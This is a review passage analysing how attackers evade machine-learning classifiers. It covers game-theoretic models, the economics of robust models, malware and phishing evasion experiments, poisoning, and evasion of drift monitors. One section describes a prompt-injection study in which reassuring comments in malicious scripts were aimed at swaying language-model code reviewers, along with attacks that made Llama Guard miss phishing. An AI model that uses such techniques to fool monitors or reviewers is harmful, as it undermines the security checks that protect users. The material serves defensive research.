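Brückner and Scheffer wrote the provider's problem as one optimisation inside another. Leaving aside ties, the provider chooses the filter weights w* by solving

w* = argmin over w of C_provider(w, D(w)), where D(w) = argmin over D of C_sender(w, D)

Brückner and Scheffer model spam filtering as a game between an email provider and senders who alter their messages. The provider tries to minimize classification errors and the complexity of the filter. The senders try to minimize the number of blocked messages and how much they change their mail. Earlier work usually assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the provider loses. Brückner and Scheffer objected that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. A filter built for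 the worst case therefore guards against attacks that nobody has a reason to make.

In one experiment, several filters were trained on 400 old messages at a time and tested on later mail from four collections. A filter built on the assumption that senders want their mail delivered beat a standard support vector machine in 69 statistically significant comparisons and lost in 6. It also beat a filter built on the assumption that senders want to harm the provider, by 48 comparisons to 9. On a collection that covered only about three months, most methods did equally well, and on another the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The spammers in these archives were not reacting to the filters under test, so the experiment shows that such a filter copes better with later mail, but not that it would withstand someone who had studied it.

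In the model of Hardt and colleagues, acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so a person changes their input from x to y only if the change costs less than 2. The provider wants to classify people correctly by their original data. This is easy when each input has a fixed cost, regardless of where the person started, and the cost of changing x to y is the difference between their costs. The provider then needs only one threshold, which it raises by the amount people would spend to cross it.

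Their example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict how well a child will do. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and parents would buy up to 50 extra books to secure a place. The school should then require 150. Families with fewer than 100 books won't buy enough to qualify, because they would need more than 50. But this kind of robustness also imposes a cost on honest users, since a family that already owns 120 books now has to buy 30 more.

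Changing a spam message mostly costs the spammer revenue, since a message without its link sells nothing. Hardt and colleagues simulated such changes on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. Their method beat a support vector machine even when spammers changed little and the method used the wrong costs. However, they chose the costs fairly arbitrarily and did not test how real spammers would respond. Hardt and colleagues also proved that, for costs without this simple structure, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the optimum is intractable.

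Secrecy doesn't protect the provider in this model, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a good deal from the verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines another problem with secrecy, which is that the provider no longer knows what people believe about its classifier. If it designs the classifier for people who know the rule, it may prepare for the wrong changes.

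Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on who updates faster. In their example, a provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer who tailors his mail to today's filter gains little, because his income for the week depends on filters that the provider trains after seeing that mail. He does better to choose messages that will still pass after the provider has responded, so in effect he moves first. For logistic regression, under their assumptions, both sides prefer this order. The result requires a large difference in speed and a provider that can measure how fast its opponents adapt, and the model does not include the cost of each retraining.

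### The case against paying for robustness

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) ask when a company should buy a robust model, meaning one that an attacker cannot easily subvert. They compare the expected cost of errors under a normal and a robust model, and conclude that most companies should not buy the robust one yet because attacks are improbable in most business settings.

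| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Accuracy of the normal model |
| p | Share of all predictions that are attacks |
| z | Accuracy that the robust model gives up |
| cₙ | Cost of an ordinary error |
| cₐ | Cost of a successful attack |
| D_R | Extra cost of making the model robust |

Leaving out D_R for the moment, the two models cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

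On the left, the normal model makes its ordinary errors and every attack succeeds. On the right, the robust model makes slightly more ordinary errors, but attacks succeed only at its ordinary error rate. (The text of the paper says that the robust model stops every attack, which would change the result very little.) If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to

z = Ap

For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its predictions, Ap is 0.95 percentage points. A robust version is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Once the company also has to pay for the robust model, each error must cost at least

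cₙ = D_R / (Ap − z)

Suppose the robust model gives up half a percentage point of accuracy and costs an extra $100,000 over ten million predictions, or one cent each. It prevents 45,000 more errors than it causes, so it pays if an error costs more than $2.22. If it gives up more than 0.95 points, it causes more errors than it prevents, and no cost per error can justify it. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount.

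They admit that equal costs are unrealistic. A borrower who defaults may still pay something back, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. Solving the first equation for z without that assumption gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

With the same 95% and 1%, a successful attack that costs ten times as much as an ordinary error raises the acceptable loss of accuracy from 0.95 to 8.7 points. At a hundred times the cost it is 48 points. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on p and cₐ, and the paper measures neither. Raff and colleagues filled in a grid of nine situations from the scenario and their own judgment:

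| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box (partial knowledge) | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic, p near 0 | Unrealistic, p near 0 | Impractical, p near 0 |
| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable by other means, p low | Solvable by other means, p low | Impractical, p near 0 |
| Evasion | Realistic, p low | Realistic, p medium | Impractical, p near 0 |

They therefore assumed the low probability of attack rather than deriving it from the model. Evasion is also the most serious threat in their own grid. They call it realistic in two of the three columns and say that a robust model would be an important defence in such cases. They do report that grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. A cut of that size would lengthen the spammer's break-even time from 32 hours to four days, which would stop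 him only if the provider repaired the filter within that time.

Their eight case studies come mainly from ATLAS, with some well-known research papers added:

| Case | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Strings that made the Cylance antivirus product accept malware | Robust learning was one of the few workable remedies |
| Copying a machine-translation service by querying it | Covering all languages would take more effort than building a rival |
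| A leaked face-recognition dataset | Basic security had failed first |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | The patch draws attention, and a person can crop it out |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter with a copied model | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Tax fraud through a face check in China | Stronger proof of identity would have helped more |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Google needed no remedy |
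| A sound that fools speaker verification | It needs a known room, and the operator can restrict devices |

The Cylance case shows how reusing an attack affects both c and p. Cylance's product included a list of trusted content to prevent false alarms. An attacker could take the software apart, find strings from that list and put them in a malicious file. Finding the strings takes skill, but once they are known, the cost c for the next malware author is close to zero, so almost any income makes the attack worthwhile. As more authors use the trick, p rises. If 2% of scanned files are malicious and one in twenty of those uses the trick, p is 0.1%. If half of them use it, p is 1%, and the company can accept ten times the loss of accuracy in exchange for a robust model. The same would apply to evasion text that several actors copy from one another.

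The choice of cases also favours the conclusion. Raff and colleagues excluded incidents in which people did all the work by hand, although manual editing is the method of making adversarial data that MITRE labels as Realized. They also argue that malware authors have an easier option, because common "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents, already get past antivirus software. That is a good reason to expect few attackers to run optimisation algorithms, but the scanner's owner has to deal with the missed malware whichever method the attacker used.

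Much of their practical advice fits the profit inequality. Requiring a credit card or an access key raises the attacker's costs, and retraining limits how long an attack works. They mention quarterly retraining as a slow version of this. It would be very slow in the spam example, where an evasion that began just after a retraining could earn about $135,000 in 90 days. Random audits would give the company an estimate of p. They make exceptions for governments, banks and firms that supply models to other firms. They expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest way in as companies improve the rest of their security.

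### Who would want the erosion itself?

The spammer in these examples makes money whether or not anyone loses trust in the filter, so integrity erosion is a by-product of his attacks. Someone who wants to discredit the classifier depends on much more than causing errors. A rival who spends $2,000 on causing errors earns nothing unless customers hear about the errors and leave, and some of those customers will choose a different competitor.

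Fast repair takes away the spammer's income, but it may help a saboteur who wants to run up the provider's costs. If each new variant costs the saboteur $100 and each repair costs the provider $3,000, responding faster could make the provider pay more often. The provider would do better to make repairs cheaper or remove the weakness that makes new variants possible.

Most of the game models leave out the saboteur. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the attacker gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail, and in Hardt and colleagues' model, people care only about being accepted. Brückner and Scheffer tested the closest equivalent, a worst-case sender who gains whatever the provider loses. The filter built for that sender did worse on real mail, which fits the view that spammers mostly want delivery, but this is weak evidence because the filters also differed in their mathematics.

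Documented cases of evasion for gain are easy to find. Dalvi and colleagues describe spammers who padded and disguised their messages, then found new tricks when filters adapted. In the Chinese tax case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million. In both cases the attackers wanted money, and any loss of confidence in the filters or the face check was a side effect.

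There is much less evidence of deliberate erosion. Google and Bing were rivals, but in their dispute Google wanted to prove copying, not to make a classifier fail. Raff and colleagues cite hostile states as a reason for governments to invest in robust models, but they don't describe an incident in which a state tried to discredit one. None of their eight cases involves protesters.

Their closest example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, which caused a public backlash against Microsoft. The users had no obvious financial motive and seem to have acted at least partly to embarrass the company. But they were poisoning a text generator rather than evading a classifier.

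## Laboratory experiments: how often evasion succeeds

An attacker's earnings depend on how many of his altered inputs get past the classifier. Experiments usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of originally detected malicious inputs that the classifier misses after they are altered. This rate excludes any malware the classifier already missed, so a rate of 80% does not mean that it misses 80% of all malware. Comparing the rate with that of a simpler attack shows how much the attacker's method adds. If random edits succeed 60% of the time, a more sophisticated attack that succeeds 80% of the time adds only 20 percentage points.

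### A learned attack on Android malware detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware detectors from the research literature. They call their study the largest of malware evasion so far. It used 224,965 Google Play apps published between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of which were malicious.

The attacker can submit each app up to 20 times and learns only whether the detector classifies it as malicious or benign. He can't see the detector's scores or training data, but he has a substitute detector trained on other apps and a few thousand pieces of code from harmless apps. Adding these pieces to the malware doesn't change its existing code, so it should keep working.

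The attacking program trains on the substitute by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. At each step it either adds a piece of code or submits the app. It gains 100 points for an evasion and loses one point for each added piece and each failed submission. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the next step based on the app's current features. The attacker then uses the policy against the real target, including on apps that were not used in training.

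McFadden and colleagues compared this attack with three earlier ones and with random edits. In the "matched" tests, the substitute had the same design and features as the target. Most of the 1,764 pairings in the full set were between detectors that differ.

| Attack | Success, matched | Success, all pairings | Average submissions, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
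| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random edits | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

APG is the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues described in the theory section. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attacks, which normally use the target's scores but here had to use the substitute's.

The row for random edits is perhaps the most important. An attacker who adds harmless code at random, and tries up to 20 times, gets past these detectors more than half the time. A learned policy raises the success rate by about 19 percentage points. So an attacker with a stock of suitable code may need little effort and no sophisticated algorithm. The exception was DRMD, a detector that itself uses reinforcement learning. In matched tests, random edits got past it only 16.8% of the time, while the learned policy succeeded 90.2% of the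 time. The policy's success rate fell to 41.1% when the substitute differed from DRMD in design, features and training period.

In the same experiment, only 43.3% of the apps that had fooled the substitute model also fooled the target, so most attacks did not transfer. The policy did much better because it could add more code in response to the target's verdicts.

McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change the features rather than rebuilding and running every altered app. Their claim that the apps still work therefore depends on the earlier research that collected the pieces. The success rates also depend on how apps were labelled. The main tests counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. Raising the threshold to four increased success across all pairings from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because clearer examples gave the attacker a better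 substitute.

### How much the attack adds to ordinary misses

The detectors missed a lot of unaltered malware. The table shows these miss rates next to the attack's success rates. McFadden and colleagues tested the attack only on malware that every detector had caught. The miss rates are for detectors trained on 2021 apps. The success rates also include detectors trained on 2022 apps, except in the last row.

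| When the malware appeared | Missed without an attack | Attack success on malware that all detectors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same year as the training data | 35.6% | 70.0% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Take 100 malicious apps from the same year as the training data. The detector misses about 36 of them anyway. If the attack succeeds on 70% of the other 64, it adds 45 misses. A year later, the detector misses 64 without an attack and the attack adds only 28, although its success rate is higher. (This applies the measured rate to all caught malware. The real number may be larger, since apps that fooled none of the seven detectors are probably the hardest to disguise.)

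An old detector already misses so much that an attack can add few further misses. In this example, ordinary misses outnumber those the attack adds by more than two to one after a year, so an operator who blamed every miss on attackers would greatly overstate their effect.

### Targets that keep retraining

Operators retrain classifiers to deal with drift, and in the economic models a fast repair could remove the attacker's profit. McFadden and colleagues tested whether routine retraining does this. Each month, they retrained the detector on the 400 new apps it had classified with the least confidence, using the correct labels.

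They also tried adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples with their correct labels. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack policy with full access to the detector, then trained the detector on the evasive apps that the policy had produced. The table gives averages over about three years. Accuracy here is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the true positive rate. The maximum is 100.

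| Detector | F1 on unaltered apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining that includes new attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

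Monthly retraining nearly doubled the detector's F1 score but did little to stop the attack. The new training apps reflected changes in malware but included no examples of this kind of disguise. Retraining even weakened a hardened detector, raising the success rate of black-box attacks from 0.4% to 20.6%.

The attacker in these tests never updated his policy, so the last row doesn't show that hardening solves the problem. When McFadden and colleagues trained a new white-box policy against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, and a white-box version of APG succeeded 16.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened on APG's examples instead, 62.4% of the learned attacks succeeded.

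New editing options helped the attacker far more. In another test, the defender trained against attacks that used half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore protects mainly against edits that the defender already knows about. It also reduced the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

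### Attacks that also face a drift monitor

Some operators add a drift monitor, a second program that checks whether incoming files or the classifier's overall pattern of scores differ from those seen in training. The classifier decides only which side of its boundary a file lies on, so the monitor can flag an altered file as unusual even when the classifier labels it benign.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose one number describes each file. Most benign training files are within about 1 of 0, and most malicious ones are within about 1 of 10. The classifier labels files below 5 as benign and files above 5 as malicious, so the attacker alters a malicious file until its number falls below 5.

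Two published monitors would judge the result differently. CADE compares the file's distance d from the centre of a class with the median distance d̃ of that class's training files:

anomaly score = |d − d̃| / (b·d̃)

Here b is a constant, and CADE uses the file's lowest score over all classes. The other monitor, Transcendent, compares the file's distance from a decision boundary with that of the training files. In the table, b and d̃ are both assumed to be 1.

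| Altered file's position | Classifier | CADE's score | Distance from the boundary, used by Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Benign | 3, unusual | 1, unusual |
| −1 | Benign | 0, normal | 6, normal |
| −8 | Benign | 7, unusual | 13, normal |

The classifier accepts all three files. Both monitors flag the file at 4 as unusual because it has barely crossed the boundary. The file at −8 is so far past the benign files that CADE flags it, but Transcendent rates it as clearly benign.

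Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found much the same pattern with real data. They trained classifiers on 22,306 Windows files from the BODMAS collection and on 45,489 Android apps. In their scenario, analysts inspect the 500 new files that the monitor ranks as most unusual, out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the monitor does not rank it among those 500.

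The attacker knows 10% of the training data, uses it to build substitute models, and then computes one set of changes to apply to every malware sample. He may only increase features, because lowering them could break the program, and for the Windows files he may alter only 17 of 2,381. Over 30 runs, changes of up to 0.25, on features scaled from 0 to 1, evaded the Windows classifier on its own 77.7% of the time, and changes of up to 0.75 evaded it every time. On Android, success rose from 72.1% with 50 altered features to 98.9% with 500. Yang and colleagues tested malware from the classifier's training set, so the classifier would presumably have caught nearly all of it unaltered.

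When CADE was the monitor, enlarging an already large change could lower the combined success rate, because it pushed files away from the benign centre. Against Transcendent, when both monitors used the same kind of underlying model, large changes aimed only at the classifier worked better than changes aimed at the benign centre. An attacker who doesn't know which monitor is in use may therefore choose the wrong changes.

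Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning. Their attacker adds a hidden pattern, called a backdoor trigger, to harmless files that end up in the training data. The retrained classifier then accepts malware that carries the same pattern. With as few as 100 poisoned files, the attack could succeed 100% of the time against the Windows classifier alone. But when the attack targeted both the classifier and the monitor, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered its success rate.

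This happens because CADE's underlying model compresses each file into a few numbers and has to reconstruct the original from them, so it must keep different files apart. Once poisoned files crowd the space around the benign centre, the model starts to put files with the trigger farther out. In one Windows test, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files grew from 100 to 1,000. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because he supplied every file added during retraining.

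A monitor can also watch the classifier's scores as a group and ignore individual files. Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied this kind of monitor in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, using 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files from BODMAS. Their attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and may move every feature up or down by a set amount. They changed only the feature values and built no working programs, so their results describe the classifier's sensitivity, not the performance of finished malware.

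They measured drift with the population stability index, which rises as two sets of scores become less alike. When they raised the permitted change per feature from 0.005 to 0.1 standard deviations, attack success rose from 3.10% to 72.04% and average drift rose from 0.103 to 0.511. The 3.10% may well be ordinary error, since the classifier was a little over 95% accurate on unaltered files and the paper gives no separate miss rate for them.

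They then penalised the attack for making altered malware look different from the original. The next table compares three such penalties at the same permitted change of 0.1.

| Penalty on the attack | Attack success | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.04% | 0.511 |
| Change in the relative sizes of the features (KL divergence) | 52.73% | 0.378 |
| Total distance moved (ℓ₂) | 3.09% | 0.076 |
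| Difference between whole batches of files (MMD) | 58.48% | 0.299 |

Acharya and Zhang considered the distance penalty the most promising, but it kept drift low mainly by stopping the attack. The batch penalty looks more dangerous at a permitted change of 0.2, where it reached 94.91% success with a drift of 0.333, less than the unpenalised attack caused at 0.1. Its effect depends on the size of the change, since it increased drift in tests with much smaller changes.

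These drift figures probably overstate the drift an operator would see. Acharya and Zhang compared a whole set of malware with an altered version of the same set. A deployed monitor receives mostly benign files and doesn't know which of the rest are malicious, so a few altered files would hardly change the overall pattern. A monitor such as CADE, which ranks individual files, has a better chance of finding a small campaign.

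### Reassuring comments in malicious code

Some firms now use language models to check code, so attackers can try to influence the check by writing text for the model to read. Prompt injection is text placed in the material a language model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. *Threat report* (2026), by the American internet infrastructure and security company Cloudflare, describes a test of a mild form of it. The company had found a customer's script with thousands of lines of comments, which don't affect how a program runs, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

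Its researchers took 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments and asked seven unnamed language models for a verdict, in 18,400 calls altogether. (One hundred scripts in 23 versions would need 16,100 calls for seven models and 18,400 for eight, a difference that Cloudflare does not explain.)

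The models detected 67.3% of the original scripts on average. They detected 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, and about 98% to 99% when comments made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concluded that a few reassuring comments can help an attacker evade detection, but a large number makes the attack easier to detect.

But the share of comments also depends on the size of the file. Twenty comments are a tiny part of a 3 MB script and a large part of a short one. Cloudflare's breakdown by size keeps the two effects apart much better:

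| File size | Scripts | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Adding 20 comments changed detection within each row by between −7.2 and +4.9 points, and the largest drop is based on only three scripts. Detection differed far more between rows, and the models missed more than 80% of the largest scripts even with no comments added.

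File size alone could produce the drop to 53.3%. The models detected about 91% of the original scripts under 3 MB and 17.6% of those above it. If just over half of the verdicts in the under-1% group came from scripts over 3 MB, average detection would be about 53% even if the comments had no effect. These large scripts are a third of the whole sample, and they should be more common in a group defined by a low share of comments. File size could also explain the 99% figure, because files with a very high share of comments are mostly small, and the models nearly always detected small files anyway.

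Adding comments did affect detection by particular models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% with 20 comments. Another detected 65% of the originals, 75% with 20 comments and 91% with 1,000. Across the seven models, the changes at 20 comments almost cancelled out, with average detection at 68.0% without comments and 67.4% with 20, but the average rose to 74.6% with 1,000. An attacker who knows which model he faces could gain from adding comments, but one who has to guess could easily make detection more likely.

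The effect of size is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared scripts that were already large or small instead of enlarging any themselves, and large scripts may differ in other ways. Scripts over 3 MB exceeded the longest input that any of the models accepted, about 2.8 MB, so a model may never have received the malicious part. Cloudflare says that models also overlooked malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries surrounded it.

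At 1,000 comments, two of the more advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated results by share of comments. If a security system lets a script through when it receives no verdict, each of those answers would be a successful evasion that the percentages omit.

Cloudflare, which sells security services, ran the test on its own platform and scripts. It doesn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. All the scripts were malicious, so there is no false positive rate, and a model that flagged every script would have scored 100%. Cloudflare recommends deleting the comments before the model reads the code.

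### Phishing emails and websites

Results on phishing vary just as much between systems. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested 18 kinds of attack on 100 phishing emails. The targets were six general language models and Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content. The study counted only emails that a system had flagged before the attack.

One attack added a sentence that misdescribed the purpose of the email. It made Llama Guard 3, the only specialised safety classifier among the seven systems tested, miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught, while the language models missed between 0% and 28%. Llama Guard 3 always gives the same answer to the same input, so chance did not cause the change.

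Jev, the system that resisted the attack completely, had initially flagged only 62 of the 100 emails. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate but a high miss rate when it isn't under attack. The study also included an automated search for successful attacks on 50 emails, which succeeded on 6 or 7 against Jev and 13 to 20 against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The margins of error are wide because the sample is so small.

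*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) studied how easily an attacker can disguise a phishing website. It used four kinds of classifier and 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. All four classifiers performed well on unaltered pages, with an AUC of at least 0.979. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random phishing page a higher score than a random legitimate one.

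The study assigned a cost, in its own units, to each possible change to a feature and looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a page through. The median cost was 2 for every type of classifier, and more than 80% of the lowest-cost evasions used the same three superficial features. Replacing one model with a more complex one therefore gained the defender almost nothing. The study also gives a simple proof that if half of the detected pages can escape through one change at the lowest possible cost, the median equals that cost, however accurate the classifier is. To raise the median, the defender has to use different features or increase the cost of the changes.

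Results for SpecularNet, a phishing detector that examines how the parts of a page fit together, support the idea that the choice of features matters. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports that the detector stayed robust overall when its developers altered the code of phishing pages, although its performance dropped measurably on one of two datasets. The developers used an existing set of manipulations, so an attacker who studied the detector might do better.

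### From a success rate to missed attacks

To turn a laboratory rate into a number of extra misses, an operator needs three more figures:

extra misses = M × a × s × (1 − q)

Suppose a classifier would normally catch 10,000 malicious inputs a month, and attempts to evade it succeed 78.8% of the time, as in the Android study. If attackers try to evade it with 1% of those inputs, and other defences stop 90% of the successful evasions, about 8 extra malicious inputs get through each month. If attackers try with half of the inputs and no other defence stops them, 3,940 get through.

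The experiments measure only s. The researchers chose which files to attack and attacked all of them, so a was 100% by design. Real attackers may also prevent the malicious content from reaching the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses verified by Japan's computer emergency response centre and found that automated scanners often could not retrieve the phishing content. In this one collection of addresses, the share of such cases rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024. Laboratory tests skip the retrieval step by giving the page directly to the classifier, but a classifier's resistance to altered pages makes no difference if the scanner never receives the page.

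Most of the tests also leave out other defences. Yang and colleagues included one, the drift monitor, and it changed which attacks worked best. In Cloudflare's test, the company's blocking rules had already identified all 100 scripts, including every script that a language model missed.

None of the experiments included customers. The researchers knew the correct label of every input and could count each error as soon as it happened, whereas an operator usually finds out about a missed file later, if at all. The 379,680 attack evaluations in the Android study are strong evidence that crafted inputs cause errors, but nobody was relying on the detectors, so the study could not measure how those errors affect trust.

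## What attackers are seen doing to deployed detectors

Attackers caught evading deployed detectors usually use simple, manual methods. The main evidence comes from phishing websites. At a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess, and few practitioners seemed worried by the attacks in academic papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared this impression with a company's data in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023).

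"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, which found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. The paper also uses data from a well-known security company that runs a deep-learning detector of phishing pages. In July 2022, about 9,000 pages scored so close to the decision boundary that experts had to check them by hand.

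The researchers examined these phishing pages to learn why the detector was uncertain. The vast majority differed from anything in its training data, which can happen without any attempt at evasion, for instance when a phisher imitates a company missing from that data. The researchers studied a small subset of the remaining pages and found techniques that had been common knowledge for decades. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, describe these as restyled company names and stretched logos. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Two members of the team, Anderson and Roundy (2023), in *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, later counted 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

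The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers cite the finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that looks for intruders in network traffic, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It gives plausible reasons, chiefly that outsiders cannot see the model or easily send it test inputs, but reports no new search for cases.

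Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, but a criminal who earns money every day until the provider repairs the detector may well prefer the faster method.

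Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, shows why finding an evasion by querying the detector is harder in practice than in theory. Lowd and Meek's search methods need a clear answer to each query. Facebook runs several layers of checks, and the first ones are meant to stop bulk activity such as repeated testing. Facebook uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which of his changes affected it.

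### Research detectors and real phishing pages

In a much larger test, Ji and colleagues collected 15.7 million phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of them. After removing error pages and limiting the number of near-identical pages, they tested published detectors on the remaining 451,514 phishing pages. These detectors compare a page's logo or overall look with reference images of known brands.

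The table shows results for the 312,355 pages that imitated brands the detectors covered. The last column gives the share of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Caught, original references | Caught, updated references | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 74.5% | 88.0% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 81.3% | 84.8% | 4.0% |
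| PhishZoo | 77.2% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39.1% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 30.6% | 31.3% | 26.4% |

With the original references, the six detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the phishing pages. Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found 13 kinds of visible manipulation, most of them involving the logo. Phishers had changed the logo's colour, put the company's name in capitals or left the logo out, which gives a detector that identifies brands by their logos nothing to compare. This agrees with the earlier finding about simple tricks and is based on a far larger set of pages.

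They also found pages that exploited the design of the detectors. Some detectors look for a login form before they classify a page as phishing, and some phishers had removed the form. Other pages had logos that the models confused with legitimate ones. The attackers in these cases may have known how the detectors work, although they didn't need an algorithm to remove a form.

A detector can also miss a page that wasn't designed to evade it. About half of Phishpedia's misses occurred because its reference list of brand logos was out of date. When Ji and colleagues added newer versions of the logos, its detection rate rose by 13.5 percentage points. The phishers had probably never encountered these research detectors, so a logo in capitals could be an attempt to get past some commercial filter, or just careless work.

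A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) examined hundreds of phishing pages that a large security company's detector had failed to block outright in late 2022. Most were crude enough that people would probably become suspicious. The study showed a selection to 126 people without telling them it was about phishing. Most participants easily recognised some of the pages, but a few well-made ones fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise, which suggests that users are least likely to notice the detector errors that harm them.

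### Testing drafts until nothing flags them

Malware authors can test their code against detectors before releasing it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes how they upload an early version to a public service such as VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products. They read the results, change the code and upload it again until no product flags the file. This black-box attack requires no substitute model or mathematics.

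Malware authors can test drafts against a scanner before release, which makes its published detection rate a poor guide to how it will do on new malware. Suppose a scanner has a 95% chance of catching each draft, independent of the others. The author needs 20 drafts on average to find one that passes. He releases only that one, so the scanner's detection rate on the malware he releases is zero, at least until the next update. Real drafts are not independent, because the author learns from each result, so he may need fewer than 20.

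For this practice, Saul and colleagues cite *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015), which used data from Anubis, a public sandbox. A sandbox runs a program in an isolated environment and records what it does, whereas a multi-scanner service reports which products flag the file. In a later blog post, Graziano put the collection at more than 30 million samples over six years. The researchers found cases in which malware developers used the sandbox to test their programs or develop new ways of evading analysis. They built a method that recognises such files from their code, behaviour and submission details, and reported good accuracy.

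They also found that malware from 12 well-known campaigns had reached the sandbox before anyone publicly disclosed the campaigns. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, to 44 months for the spying tool Regin, with a median of 13 months. A victim or an analyst could have uploaded some of the files, and an early upload doesn't mean that antivirus products missed the file for all that time. Graziano wrote that his company usually detected threats within hours, and that the early samples had been mislabelled and not connected with the right campaign.

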